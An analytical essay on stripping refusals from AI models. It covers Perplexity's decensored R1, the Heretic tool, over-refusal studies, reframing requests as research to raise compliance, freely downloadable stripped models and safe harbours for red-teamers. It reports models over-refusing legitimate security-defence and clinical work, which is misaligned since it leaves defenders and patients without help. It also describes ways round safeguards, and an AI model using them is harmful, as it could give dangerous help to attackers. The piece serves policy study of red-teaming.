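DeepSeek's R1 answered sensitive questions with pre-approved Communist Party messaging, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity changed this. Human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and the company built a multilingual classifier to detect them. The classifier flagged 40,000 prompts as sensitive. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on questions paired with curated answers.

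Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776*, its fine-tuned version of R1, reports tests on more than 1,000 examples. Human annotators and AI graders measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. It performed about as well as the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The card gives no results for requests about weapons or crime. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals on subjects absent from the training data, so Perplexity may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals of these requests while deliberately removing other limits.

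Weidmann, Heretic's developer, calls safety alignment in general "censorship", Stokel-Walker reports. R1 is a good example for Weidmann's side, because a developer can train a model to avoid a question about dissidents in the same way as a question about poisons. The researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make a similar argument in a position paper whose title accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building "a Censor's Toolkit". They think techniques for aligning a model with chosen values can also serve censorship and manipulation, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety*. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* goes further, arguing that people must call alignment censorship to hold AI companies and the states that influence them accountable.

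These arguments are right that a refusal isn't legitimate just because a developer trained it into a model, but it doesn't follow that every refusal is illegitimate. Perplexity targeted the topics where it thought DeepSeek's limits were wrong, while Heretic tries to remove refusals on every topic. Weidmann could reply that whoever chooses the topics is also acting as a censor, and that adults should decide for themselves what to ask. That reply is persuasive for politics and fiction but weaker for requests about weapons, where most of the risk falls on people who never chose to use the model.

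Counting only lost refusals of *harmful* requests could improve the effect test, but somebody would have to decide what is harmful. Chinese censors would presumably include questions about dissidents. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a less extreme version of the problem, in which models decline to help people evade a rule without considering whether the rule is just or the authority behind it legitimate. Most tests of over-refusal would miss this mistake, because they count a refusal as mistaken only if the request is safe, and these requests involve breaking a rule. A developer who corrected the mistake might therefore seem to have weakened a safeguard.

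### Over-refusal as a justification

Security teams have a well-documented complaint about over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models, all now obsolete, refused 12.2% of the requests or gave only evasive help. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By task, it ranged from zero for reading logs to 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack.

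The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them, but they were responding to more than individual words. A classifier that knew only whether a prompt contained such words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57 at predicting refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned to decline whatever resembles an attack, which can include requests for help stopping one, since those also discuss attacks.

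Hugging Face ran into the same obstacle when it investigated the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

*When guardrails go wrong* treats the episode as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. That seems right, but the episode is a weak argument for removing refusals. Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, and it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

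A team that does need to change a model can try to remove only the mistaken refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this: training the model to draw a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and adjusting its internal activations in the layers that matter most for safety. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) studied models that answer from documents they have looked up. Harmful text in those documents could make a model refuse a harmless medical or chemical question. They steered the model's internal state towards patterns associated with safe answers while it was running, which reduced the mistaken refusals and preserved the legitimate ones without retraining.

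A hospital could test its fine-tuned model on 200 clinical questions and 200 clearly harmful requests. In this invented example, the original model refuses 60 of the clinical questions and 190 of the harmful requests.

| Invented numbers | Clinical questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| After a narrow change | 6 of 200 | 188 of 200 |
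| After a broad change | 2 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

The narrow change removes over-refusals and almost nothing else. Compared with it, the broad change helps with only four more clinical questions and removes 148 more refusals of harmful requests. Under an effect test based only on the list of harmful requests, the broad change would count as circumvention and the narrow one would not. That is probably the right result, whatever the hospital intended.

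Such lists are harder to write for security work and mental health. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals interpret refusals, describes how a refusal can keep a chatbot within appropriate boundaries but can also add to someone's distress or discourage them from seeking care. A hospital that treated every mental health refusal as a mistake might remove some that its own clinicians want.

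### When anyone can download the result

A hospital's altered model normally stays inside the hospital, while a published model is available to strangers. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, complained in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Weidmann answers that altering a model doesn't mean anyone will misuse it. Both can be right. If one download in 100,000 went to somebody planning a serious crime, about 130 of the 13 million downloads that Weidmann reports would be dangerous and the rest harmless.

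*Guardrails Under Test* reports on a pilot by the group Tech Against Terrorism, which sent harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 replies. Two of the models had deliberately been stripped of their safety training and complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The article argues that a stripped model on private hardware would suit terrorists because it is cheap, easy to use and unobserved, with no account to close and no logs to search.

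The pilot also found serious weaknesses in models that nobody had altered. Across all 27 models, only 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the request but supplied the content. Removing refusals therefore worsens an existing problem. The article still supports publishing weights, because open models let institutions run capable systems on their own infrastructure. It recommends that developers test how well refusals resist removal before they release a model.

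Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising open models, but supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. In July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in favour of open weights, claiming that a broad community of researchers can make them safer. Wright notes that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

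How widely a person distributes an altered model seems a better guide to its danger than the person's motives. A red team that deletes its altered copy and a publisher who uploads one may have made the same change to the weights, but criminals can obtain only the publisher's copy. But distribution matters less when the alteration is easy to repeat.

### What could show intent

Both the intent test and the purpose test depend on what a person wanted, and the person's own statement is poor evidence of that. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts in which student defenders said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the competition, and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly in sensitive requests, which would explain part of the gap. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to leave out the statement,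 the rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that fall could have come from asking again.

The models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot were more trusting. When the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Models that believe such statements help attackers who lie, and models that distrust them turn away honest defenders. Bayes' rule shows why neither policy works well. After a new piece of evidence, the odds that a person is honest are

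odds before × P(evidence | honest) ÷ P(evidence | malicious)

If honest and malicious people are equally likely to write "I am authorised", the sentence doesn't change the odds that the writer is honest. Suppose instead that a provider checks where applicants work, and that 80% of honest applicants pass but only 2% of malicious ones do. Passing then multiplies the odds that an applicant is honest by 40, so odds of 99 to 1 become 3,960 to 1.

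What people do is usually better evidence of their purpose than what they say, though some conduct shows only that they meant to remove refusals, not why. Anyone who runs Heretic wants fewer refusals, but the person could be a novelist or a fraudster. A training set full of harmful requests and complete answers is unlikely to be for a customer service model, but a red team might need one. The tests people run on a model are better evidence of why they changed it. Perplexity tested whether its model would discuss censored subjects, while some uploaders on Hugging Face tested whether theirs would write working ransomware.

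What a person does after learning of a problem also matters. If a shop finds that its chatbot has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, and repairs it, the change was an accident. If the shop keeps using the weakened model because its answers increase sales, it can no longer claim that it didn't intend the model to behave that way. This evidence exists only if someone tests the model and records the results.

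### Safe harbours and vetted access

Independent red teams often lack permission, so a rule based on authority puts them most at risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws, and that they not suspend researchers' accounts for doing it.

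The fear of reprisal had some basis. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes a model's owner that banned a researcher who had found that the model readily created copyrighted images. The owner also banned the researcher's later accounts and added to its terms a threat to "come find" users whose infringement cost it money.

Longpre and colleagues adapted their definition of good faith from the US Justice Department's. It requires researchers to work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, to design the work to avoid harming anyone, and to use the results mainly to promote safety. Someone who trains away a model's refusals on an isolated machine, publishes the refusal rates and deletes the altered copy would probably qualify. Someone who also uploads the weights would have a harder time showing that the work was designed to avoid harm. Because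 the definition concerns the design of the research rather than its outcome, an honest test could qualify even if it went as badly as OpenAI's did in July.

Companies are poor judges of whether researchers are acting in good faith when the research embarrasses them. Longpre and colleagues complained that company access programmes favoured researchers with connections, and that some applicants never received an answer. They suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. That would make the decision more independent, although a university might also be slow to approve research on a company that funds it.

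Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. The Hacking Policy Council's proposed exemption from section 1201 would have covered research into bias and harmful outputs, on conditions much like the Justice Department's. The department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported protecting such research, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

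In January 2026, HackerOne, whose platform connects companies with people who report security flaws, announced a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that organisations can adopt voluntarily (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give AI researchers protection similar to what the Justice Department's charging policy gives security researchers.

HackerOne's existing guidance for security research, *Safe Harbor*, excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If a researcher and a company still disagree about good faith, it tells them to look to common practice in security research. Common practice may not help much with researchers who train away refusals, since Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had very different ideas of what was acceptable. A company's promise of safe harbor also covers only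 its own claims, so a training platform could agree not to ban a researcher but couldn't waive the rights of the company that made the base model.

Vetted access is meant for people who need fewer refusals in their ordinary work. The provider keeps the refusals in the public model and relaxes them for customers whose identity and work it has checked, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program. The security firm could then analyse malware without removing any safeguards itself, and the provider would have better evidence of the firm's purpose than a sentence in a prompt. Vetting has no effect on people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

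Vetting also takes time that a company under attack may not have. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. With an already approved account at a closed provider, its staff might have got their analysis, but they would still have had to send the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, to another company.
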